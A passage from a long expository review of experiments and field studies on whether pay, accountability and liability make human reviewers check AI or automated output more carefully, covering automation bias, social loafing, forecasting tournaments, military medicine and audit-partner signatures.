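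Mazes also suit a test of incentives because someone who patiently traces the route will find out whether it is right. The team had earlier used questions about Wikipedia passages to test the effects of difficulty and explanations, not pay, but stopped when the effects looked small. Many participants had skimmed the passages for key words. Most professional review is even less like a maze, since a claims reviewer may read a medical file for twenty minutes and still be unsure whether the policy covers the scan.

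### A prize for the top tenth

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to office work. They asked 2,784 American online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that were presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these statements themselves, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made with the same material.

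All participants received £1.95 for the task. Just before they started, half also learned that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy, misses or needless overrides. People who could win the prize flagged slightly more figures as wrong, including some correct ones, but the difference was too small to matter.

This pay rule is a tournament, in which a person's reward depends on how they rank against everyone else. Catching one more error pays only if it lifts them over the cutoff, whereas a bonus per right answer rewards every error caught. Someone who expects to finish in the middle has little reason to try harder, and if everyone tries harder, the ranking may hardly change. For a participant with an average chance of winning, the prize had an expected value of 7.5 pence, or about a penny for each of the seven tables, out of ten, on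 which accuracy counted.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small, or that participants may not have thought they could win it. They also suggest that participants were already doing their best and were limited by the task's difficulty. Some participants wrote that they enjoyed the work, and many spent longer on it than the researchers expected.

The errors that people caught give some support to the idea that difficulty was the limit:

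| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but participants needed some understanding of emissions accounting to apply them. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, and the rest overrode it needlessly. More effort may have done little to help those who didn't understand the difference.

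Difficulty explains less about the missed digit errors. The correct number was on the screen, and a careful comparison was enough to find the mistake, yet 18% of participants missed it. A strong incentive could have reduced those misses. The experiment therefore shows that a remote chance of 75 pence does not improve checking on this task, but it does not show what a larger or more certain payment would do.

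A little extra work had more effect than the prize. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These people made fewer corrections overall and accepted wrong figures more often, according to the final version of *Bias in the Loop*, published in Harvard Data Science Review. They also made fewer needless overrides, according to the 2025 preprint. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, but there was no difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

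The typing requirement made reviewers do extra work to reject the AI but not to accept it. A form to fill in after every override creates the same kind of sanction asymmetry. In this experiment, where four of the seven scored figures were wrong, the fall in needless overrides offset the extra misses. At an insurer, a wrongly denied scan may do far more harm than a needless override, so fewer needless overrides might not make up for the extra misses.

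A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism was the strongest predictor of performance in the study, but the researchers only measured it and did not try to change it, so making someone more sceptical might not make them a better reviewer.

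### Paying people to work without the AI

A bonus for accuracy rewards a reviewer for accepting a correct output even if the reviewer hasn't read it. Holstein and colleagues tried to avoid this by paying people extra for working out the answer themselves, as their model of over-deference recommends. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. People did better than the AI on ten photographs, worse on another ten and about equally well on the rest.

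The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 60 and set the maximum performance pay at £1.80 in each. The first group earned six pence for every right answer, however they reached it. The second earned three pence for a right answer, plus three more if they had solved the item themselves. The third earned three pence for a right answer, plus six more if they had solved the item themselves and the AI had low confidence. The equal maximum implies that about half of the photographs carried the six-pence bonus.

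| | No bonus for solving | Bonus on every item | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Average number of photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, by far more than chance could easily produce, but accuracy barely changed. The bonus on every item lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the targeted bonus raised it by one. Holstein and colleagues report both changes as highly significant, after giving more weight to participants whose results were more precise. But each change is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in a group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

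This is partly because people gamed the bonus. They chose to solve a photograph themselves and then gave the answer the AI had just shown them, which earned three pence more than accepting the AI's answer. One participant wrote that if they felt sure and the AI agreed, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". Not all of the matching answers came from gaming, because someone who honestly solves more photographs will also agree with a correct AI more often. But the group with a bonus on every item finished the most photographs while supposedly doing the most independent work, which is hard to explain if they were looking carefully at each one.

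The targeted bonus worked best on photographs where people had an advantage over the AI. Accuracy there was 57.3% with the targeted bonus, 49.9% with no bonus and 48.2% with the bonus on every item. People with no bonus accepted only 22% of the AI's answers on these photographs, probably because they could see that its confidence was low. They were already trying the hard photographs themselves and getting about half of them wrong, so the targeted bonus may have made people try harder on each photograph as well as try more of them.

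The targeted bonus also slowed participants down. They reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying the number finished by the accuracy gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 for the group with no bonus. An employer with a fixed set of cases might accept the delay in exchange for better accuracy. An insurer with a growing queue of claims would have to hire more reviewers or make some claimants wait longer.

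A final reviewer could game such a bonus even more easily than Holstein's participants, who had to pick a category after the AI's answer had disappeared from the screen. If the insurer paid its claims reviewer for each file she opened, she could open every file and approve the recommendation without reading a page. The targeted version also needs an AI whose confidence predicts its errors well. The bonus would not cover confident mistakes, which may be the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss.

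### Paying people to admit that they don't know

A reviewer who cannot tell whether an output is right can still help by declining to approve it and passing the case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline and whether money restores that willingness. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI in the study nearly always got wrong. Participants could leave any question unanswered.

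In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prepared AI answers, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. The next three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

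| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

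When the researchers stated the payment rule only once, payment did not measurably change how often people with AI declined to answer. When they reminded people of the rule at every question, payment raised that rate by about six percentage points, compared with a gap of 30 points or more between people with and without AI. A penalty that a reviewer read about in a staff handbook years ago may therefore affect her less than one she thinks about with each case. But the reminders may not be the only reason the results differed, because only the first experiment asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, which may have encouraged guessing.

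Money improved accuracy more. People with AI gave five to seven percentage points more right answers when money was at stake. When they could choose whether to ask the AI, they also asked less often (on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders, for example). Without AI, money raised accuracy in only one of the three experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so. The improvement fits that view, but people with both AI and a reward still gave far fewer right answers than people with neither.

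They also lost money by answering. Under this payment rule, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the last experiment, people who had AI advice and money at stake were right on 14% of questions, declined 7% and were wrong on the other 79%. That is an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, whereas declining all six would have cost nothing. People with money at stake but no AI advice lost about four cents on average.

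Participants had no way of knowing this, since they thought their answers were probably right. In the one paid experiment that measured confidence, people who used AI and had money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would gain an average of nearly five cents per question by answering. A larger reward would strengthen that person's reason to answer. The money could help where people already suspected the AI was wrong, but it gave them no information about when to suspect it.

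Marcoccia and colleagues call the stakes modest, but a participant could gain or lose 60 cents on top of base pay of only £0.30. The bigger limitation is that the AI was nearly always wrong. Several leading models answered most of the same questions correctly, and a reviewer who works with a generally reliable AI would often be right to trust it. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere, so the experiments measure what participants decided but not how much they checked.

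### When doctors judge for themselves and still defer

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a trial with 48 physicians, a count that includes 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers made the AI less accurate as the session went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also did not match the recording.

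Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the session, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed.

Half of the participants had to classify each heart recording before they saw the AI's advice. This made them form their own judgement every time, as a well-designed incentive is supposed to do. Their unaided accuracy did not measurably decline during the session, so they could still tell a normal heart from an abnormal one. But after seeing the advice, they changed so many right answers to wrong ones that from the second block onwards their final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the participants who saw the advice first.

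The participants had the skill to classify the sounds and had already done so, but they could not tell when to trust themselves over the AI. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves. The trial did not vary pay, so it cannot show what a bonus would have done. But a doctor who believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and she is right about 80% of the time would expect to earn more from an accuracy bonus by following the AI, so a larger bonus could have made her defer to it more.

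A warning that the AI had begun to fail would have been more useful to the reviewer than money. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can track an AI's results across many patients, so they are better placed to notice a malfunction than a doctor who sees one case at a time. The heart-sound AI in the experiment deteriorated much faster than a real system probably would. A doctor at the bedside would also have more to go on than a recording, but she might be tired or in a hurry.

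### When money changes checking

Money had its clearest effect in the maze experiment, where each right answer paid well and anyone who traced the route could find the error. In the emissions experiment, participants were unlikely to win the prize, and many lacked the knowledge needed to find some of the errors. In the film experiments, the reward was certain, but participants mistakenly believed the advice.

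The experiments gave people more reason to check than most workplaces do, because the AI was often wrong and the researchers scored the answers. If a claims reviewer were paid the maze experiment's 50 cents per right decision, and the AI were wrong on only 2% of claims, opening a file would earn her at most one extra cent on average. A bonus for correcting seeded errors could give her a stronger reason to check, but none of these experiments tested one.

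These experiments are even weaker evidence of how a professional who could lose her licence would behave. The online workers had no career to protect, didn't have to explain their decisions to anyone, and finished within minutes. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing a million dollars has the same average cost as a certain loss of ten cents, but few people would treat the two alike. A radiologist might ignore such a remote risk, or worry about it with every scan she signs. She could also protect herself without checking any better, for example by ordering another test whenever she felt unsure.

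## Experiments that make reviewers answer for their work

An employer can give a reviewer a personal stake without paying a bonus by requiring her to explain her decisions to somebody. Psychologists call this accountability, and in the laboratory they usually create it with a few sentences of instructions. Before the task, researchers tell randomly chosen participants that they will have to justify their decisions afterwards, or that somebody will examine a particular result, such as their accuracy. The other participants do the same task without being told this.

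The threat is mild, because participants who do badly risk some embarrassment in front of a stranger but not their pay or their job. Sometimes the questioning never happens. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) told participants in a hiring experiment that they would have to explain their choices, then told them at the end that they didn't have to. Experiments of this kind therefore test concern for reputation and conscience more than fear of punishment.

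### Answering for accuracy in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from a flight simulation developed at NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report for the agency, describes it. The participant steers with a joystick, watches four gauges and presses a button whenever the aircraft passes a marked point on a map. An automated aid announces these events and recommends a response. A participant makes an omission error by overlooking an event that the aid failed to announce, and a commission error by following a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradict. The commission error corresponds to a reviewer missing an error in AI output.

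Skitka had 80 students handle 100 events each. Half the students had the aid and half did not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenter had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They still handled more events correctly overall, 89 compared with 84 for students without the aid, because the aid was usually right.

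The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in its reliability doesn't explain these errors. A person who overestimates the error rate should check more than necessary, and here a check took only a glance at a gauge.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability would reduce omission and commission errors by varying what students had to answer for. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Answering for response speed or steering did not have this benefit. Kupfer and colleagues report that the students who had to answer for the quality of their decisions also verified the aid's recommendations more.

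A student who is held accountable for her steering has good reason to watch the target and rely on the aid to monitor the gauges. Similarly, a claims reviewer who is held accountable for the length of her queue has reason to leave files unopened.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

Professional pilots responded differently. For *Automation bias*, in the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, but a later analysis of the same data found that those who said they felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an earlier summary of paired studies with students and commercial pilots, reports that in both groups, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were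 more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer errors.

The finding about felt accountability is only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign an instruction but not a feeling. Conscientious pilots may check more and also feel more accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. Or a pilot may describe herself as accountable because she remembers checking the instruments carefully. The researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the planned comparison fail, which makes a chance result more likely. An airline might get better checking by hiring pilots who feel accountable, but the study doesn't show that an airline could make its current pilots feel accountable.

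Pilots may also have felt accountable already. They answer for their flying throughout their careers, so a researcher's announcement adds less for them than for a student. Skitka and colleagues noticed in their own experiments that even students expect to be evaluated in a laboratory. The comparison group therefore feels some accountability too, which makes the effect of imposing it hard to measure. The same reasoning suggests that a licensed radiologist would gain less from a reminder that she is accountable than a temporary worker who approves outputs anonymously.

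Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested whether accountability matters more when an automated decision aid is less reliable. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not held accountable. Accountability may therefore help most when there are many errors to catch. But with two levels of reliability and two of accountability, an even split would put only 13 students in each group, and an aid that is wrong 40% of the time constantly reminds people to check its output.

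### A warning about errors against a reminder of responsibility

The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues is closer to office work. Participants acted as personnel managers and used a dashboard that rated ten applicants. They had to choose the best five and rank them, first for a marketing post and then for a post running a psychosocial facility. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

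Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
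|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Time on applicants' chatbot interviews, second task | 15 seconds | 32 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. The reminder of responsibility had no measurable effect on any of them, even though people who read it reported feeling more responsible. Neither text measurably improved the choices.

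The warning raised people's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong (p in the checking condition), which gave them a reason to think that a check would find an error. The reminder affected only what they would lose from a mistake.

The evidence for the warning is modest, though. The warning made a significant difference on only four of the 18 measures of checking in the published table. Most of the 93 participants were psychology students, and without any extra text they already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, so better checking could have improved their choices only slightly. People who checked more chose better, but that is another correlation. The warning also made people rate their own decisions more highly without improving them.

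Few experiments of this kind have used current AI systems. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, describes an experiment on whether people who expect to justify a decision are less prone to selectively following algorithmic advice that matches their stereotypes. The summary gives no result. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is a registered experiment, running from October 2025 to December 2027, in which participants forecast demand for a product with or without an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how much participants trust the tool and whether participants are held accountable for its errors. This should help show whether accountability changes reliance on the AI when trust stays the same.

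### Judging the method or the result

People can be required to justify how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or be judged only on whether the result was right (outcome accountability). Psychologists long favoured process accountability, partly because of experiments like the one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in which people judged the attitudes of others. Kupfer and colleagues summarise this research as showing that process accountability improved performance but outcome accountability did not. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, since it adds pressure without showing how to succeed.

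Chang, Atanasov and colleagues objected that accountability experiments usually last a single session, so people have no chance to learn from their results. For *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), they ran a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three forms of accountability and asked them up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone had the same training in forecasting.

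People in the outcome group learned how accurate they had been whenever one of their questions was resolved, about three times a month. The process group got a monthly score for the quality of their method. Half came from measurable behaviour, such as how often they updated a forecast and how many links they included in their reasoning. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of their written justifications. A hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

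Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would match the outcome group's score by giving the correct answer about 63%, and the process group's by giving it about 59%. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones.

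The process group wrote more persuasive justifications than the outcome group. Other forecasters changed their predictions after 10.6% of readings of the process group's justifications, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group had written the justification. The hybrid group was nearly as persuasive as the process group, at 9.9%, and its individual members were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

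A further, less reliable comparison suggests that some accountability is much better than none. On a separate platform, forecasters without accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for those who answered for outcomes (lower is better). The group without accountability also received no training or feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched. Training does not seem to explain the gap, because untrained people who answered for outcomes did as well as trained ones. Feedback might explain it, since people can learn from finding out they were wrong even if they don't have to answer for it.

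The 1996 and 2017 results are consistent if outcome accountability works by letting people learn. The forecasters found out within months whether each event had happened. The claims reviewer almost never finds out whether a denial she approved was wrong, so telling her that only results matter would do little to help her learn.

Process accountability has a different weakness. Across all three groups in the tournament, people who reported using the recommended methods forecast better, but the process group, which had the strongest reason to use them, forecast worst. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for their method follow standard practice so that they can defend a bad result. A reviewer who answers for following a checklist could complete every step, still approve a wrong denial, and defend herself to auditors by showing them the completed checklist.

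### Knowing what the boss wants to hear

Accountability can also make people less accurate if they know what the person they answer to believes. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that people prefer the answer that takes the least effort. If they know their audience's views, the easiest thing is to adopt them. Having to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know can make them think harder.

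*The social context of accountability* reports an experiment in which 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward for matching the true performance scores. Half the participants also learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's view gave harsher ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate than that of participants who lacked the accountability, the information or both.

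An insurer's purchase of an expensive AI system suggests to its staff that it trusts the system. If a claims reviewer must explain her decisions to the manager who chose the system, agreeing with the AI may feel safer. A reviewer who answers to a sceptical medical director could learn to override the AI for the same reason. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, describes a related effect called policy bolstering, in which people who must justify a decision favour the method that their own part of the organisation prefers. The insurer could reduce this pressure by having someone with no stake in the AI's reputation question the reviewer, and by keeping that person's opinion of the case private until she has explained hers.

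### Feeling responsible when the AI narrows the choice

Being accountable to somebody is different from feeling responsible, and the design of the AI system can affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants supervised a delivery drone through ten short flights. Each flight ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Of six possible actions, an AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the last flight every action led to a crash, after which participants rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

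People who could select only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt as responsible as those with six. The people with only one option did not hold the developer more responsible in turn.

The single option also helped participants prevent more crashes, because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine flights. They could reject that action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Rejecting it was hardly a real alternative, since that did not solve the drone's problem. A claims reviewer who can either pay or deny a claim has more of a choice. If her software let her only approve the AI's recommendation or send the claim back to a queue, her position would be closer to that of the single-option group.

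People can feel more responsible for a mistake when their teammate is an AI than when it is a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of 1,801 people read about a bank team that made a harmful mistake with loans. The team consisted of either two people or a person and an AI, and nobody could tell who had caused the mistake. When participants imagined themselves in the team, they assigned themselves seven to ten points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if their teammate was an AI. The researchers attribute this to the belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person.

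The two findings are compatible. People seem to assign responsibility to whoever had a real choice, which is usually the human unless the system has removed the human's alternatives. But Nyilasy and colleagues studied imagined mistakes, and *Don't blame me* asked about responsibility after the flights. Neither study measured whether people who felt more responsible checked more, and in the hiring experiment, those who felt more responsible did not check more.

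### When somebody else has already checked

A final reviewer often knows that someone or something has already checked the work. People tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what and when the partner performs well. Both conditions are common when a person reviews a good AI system's work.

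Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for this effect among 42 students who inspected pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The rest received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with its findings marked in red. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked and for how long. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed five on the last 80.

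People who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people who worked alone found 4.2. They therefore missed 34% of the defects, compared with 16% for people working alone. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and said they had put in considerable effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot moved the square over the boards as thoroughly as the others but paid less attention to what they saw.

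Social loafing may not be the whole explanation. The red marks could have drawn people's attention away from the rest of the board, or people could have stopped expecting to find anything after 240 boards with no unmarked defects. If people loaf because nobody can identify their contribution, the employer can record what each checker finds. If they have stopped expecting errors, the employer can seed some for them to find.

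The second check was still useful. The robot alone missed five of the 96 defects, and the robot and a person together missed fewer than two. A person working alone would have missed about 15, assuming the same detection rate on all the boards. But an organisation that multiplied the two error rates, as if the checkers worked independently, would expect the pair to miss fewer than one.

Replacing the robot with a human colleague may not solve the problem. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products, one after the other. When the second person saw that the first was almost never wrong, they checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which crews of two were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. Participants who had learned about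 automation bias beforehand did better than those who were only prompted to verify.

The circuit-board experiment is also a problem for employers who want to judge reviewers by their process. Software can record how long a reviewer spent on a file and which pages she opened, but here such records would have shown no difference between people who overlooked 16% of the defects and people who overlooked 34%. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found no single behaviour that reliably indicated good or bad oversight. Its participants adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available, and saw less value in checking after repeated success. Some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

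### What to make the reviewer answer for

The best-supported form of accountability is telling reviewers before they start that somebody will check the accuracy of their decisions. This reduced errors among students in the flight simulation. In the tournament, once people had results to learn from, those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for method. A general reminder to reviewers that they are responsible has much weaker support. Holding reviewers accountable for speed doesn't improve their checking, and reviewers who answer to a manager whose opinion they know may shift their decisions towards that opinion.

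More caution does not always improve checking. A student in the flight simulation could settle any doubt by looking at a gauge, but a claims reviewer who is still unsure after reading the file may override the AI needlessly. Whoever examines her work should therefore count needless overrides as well as missed errors.

The insurer could draw a random sample of the reviewer's decisions each week and have an independent examiner judge them without seeing the AI's recommendations. She would then explain what evidence in the file supported each decision and learn the examiner's findings. The sample should include claims where she agreed with the AI, so that she cannot avoid questions by always agreeing with it.

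## What happened when professionals' sanctions changed

Laboratory participants who approve a wrong answer risk losing a few pence or having an awkward conversation. To study the effects of larger stakes, economists look for cases where a law, a regulator or a new machine changed what professionals risked by making mistakes. Five such changes affected American military doctors, company auditors, pollution auditors in India, tennis officials and bail judges.

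Little of this evidence involves AI. The algorithm that advised the judges was a simple points checklist, and a machine corrected the tennis officials, whereas a reviewer of AI output corrects the machine. We can therefore learn little from these studies about automation bias, or about how people review output that is nearly always right. The studies are still relevant because these professionals also had to choose between looking carefully and letting something through. They made that choice in real jobs, and other people bore much of the harm when they got it wrong.

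### Doctors whom some patients could not sue

In 1950, the US Supreme Court ruled that members of the armed forces could not sue the government for injuries connected with their service. For decades, this meant that a soldier who received negligent treatment from a military doctor on a base had no right to sue. The soldier's spouse or child could sue over their own treatment in the same hospital, and so could service members whom the military health system sent to civilian hospitals. Congress has since created an exception for soldiers, as *Captive to Negligence* (2023) describes.

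In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used this patchwork to measure how the threat of a lawsuit changes treatment. They had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on hospital inpatients, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper.

Frakes and Gruber compared soldiers treated in base hospitals, who could not sue, with soldiers treated in civilian hospitals, who could. Because the two kinds of hospital may treat everyone differently, they made the same comparison for family members and retirees, who can sue in either place. If base hospitals spent 7% less than civilian ones on soldiers and 2% less on family members, for example, the 2% would reflect the difference between hospitals, and immunity from lawsuits would account for the other five percentage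 points. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many soldiers from care they could not sue over to care they could.

Both approaches showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care, measured by spending. The difference was largest in diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber call the spending result suggestive. They found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, but active-duty soldiers are healthier than most patients, so a little extra harm from missed diagnoses would be hard to detect.

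The correction works only if the choice of hospital affects soldiers and families equally, and that choice can matter. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that childbirth care off base was slightly more intensive than care on base and had notably better outcomes. The 5% estimate may also be too low, because a base doctor who orders extra tests for family members may do the same for soldiers out of habit, which would hide part of the effect of liability.

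Liability seems to have made doctors check more without measurably improving patients' health. The checking condition may partly explain this. A doctor who orders another scan spends little of her own time on it, and the health system pays. She can therefore gain from ordering tests well beyond the point where they help patients. A check takes the claims reviewer sixteen minutes of her own time, so the same threat might prompt less extra checking from her. She might protect herself in ways that take less time, such as asking the claimant for another document or passing the claim to a specialist.

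Patients who sue over care on a base sue the United States government, so the doctors there probably had more to fear for their reputations and careers than for their savings. Even a fairly indirect stake may change what professionals do when extra caution is almost no burden to them.

### Audit partners who sign in their own name

When an accounting firm audits a company, one partner leads the work and decides whether the firm can vouch for the accounts. The partner's role resembles that of a final reviewer, because investors rely on accounts that somebody else prepared and the partner approved. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's name. In the mid-2000s, *Shareholder involvement*, a policy proposal from the accountancy institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), responded to shareholders' concerns by recommending that reports name the partner who had signed. Britain later required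 partners to sign in their own names.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British audits before and after this rule and found signs of improvement. Companies made smaller unexplained accounting adjustments, which managers can use to make profits look better, and fewer companies only just reached an earnings target. Auditors expressed reservations about more sets of accounts. They also charged more, perhaps because they did more work or wanted compensation for greater personal risk.

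All these signs are indirect, because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed in either period. The rule also took effect for British companies around the time of the financial crisis, which changed both their accounts and their auditors' caution. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) accounts for such shared shocks by comparing British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years. More analysts began to follow the British companies. This suggests the accounts had become more useful to investors, but not necessarily that auditors had caught more errors.

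Results from the United States are less encouraging. Since 2017, accounting firms there have had to publicly file the name of the partner who led each audit. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in audit quality under this rule with the change in several comparison groups and found no clear improvement.

One explanation is that American partners already had a great deal to lose. Shareholders there often sue over misleading accounts, and a regulator inspects audits and can punish the people responsible. The firm and the regulator always knew who had led an audit, so only the public learned something new from the filing. Suppose a partner has a 10% chance of losing $1 million over a bad audit, and being named publicly would add $20,000 to that loss by damaging her reputation. Her expected loss rises from $100,000 to $102,000, or 2%. If she stood to lose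 only $50,000 to begin with, the same $20,000 would raise her expected loss by 40%.

Another difference between the two countries is that a British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner's name appears in a separate form that many investors may never open. Signing might make a partner feel more responsible than having a colleague enter their name on a form. Neither paper can separate these explanations, because neither country tried both requirements.

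An insurer that considers printing the reviewer's name on each denial letter faces the same question. Its software already records who reviewed the claim, so only the claimant would learn something new. Very few claimants appeal, so unless seeing the name leads more of them to do so, printing it will do little to help anyone discover a missed error.

### Pollution auditors who no longer depended on their clients

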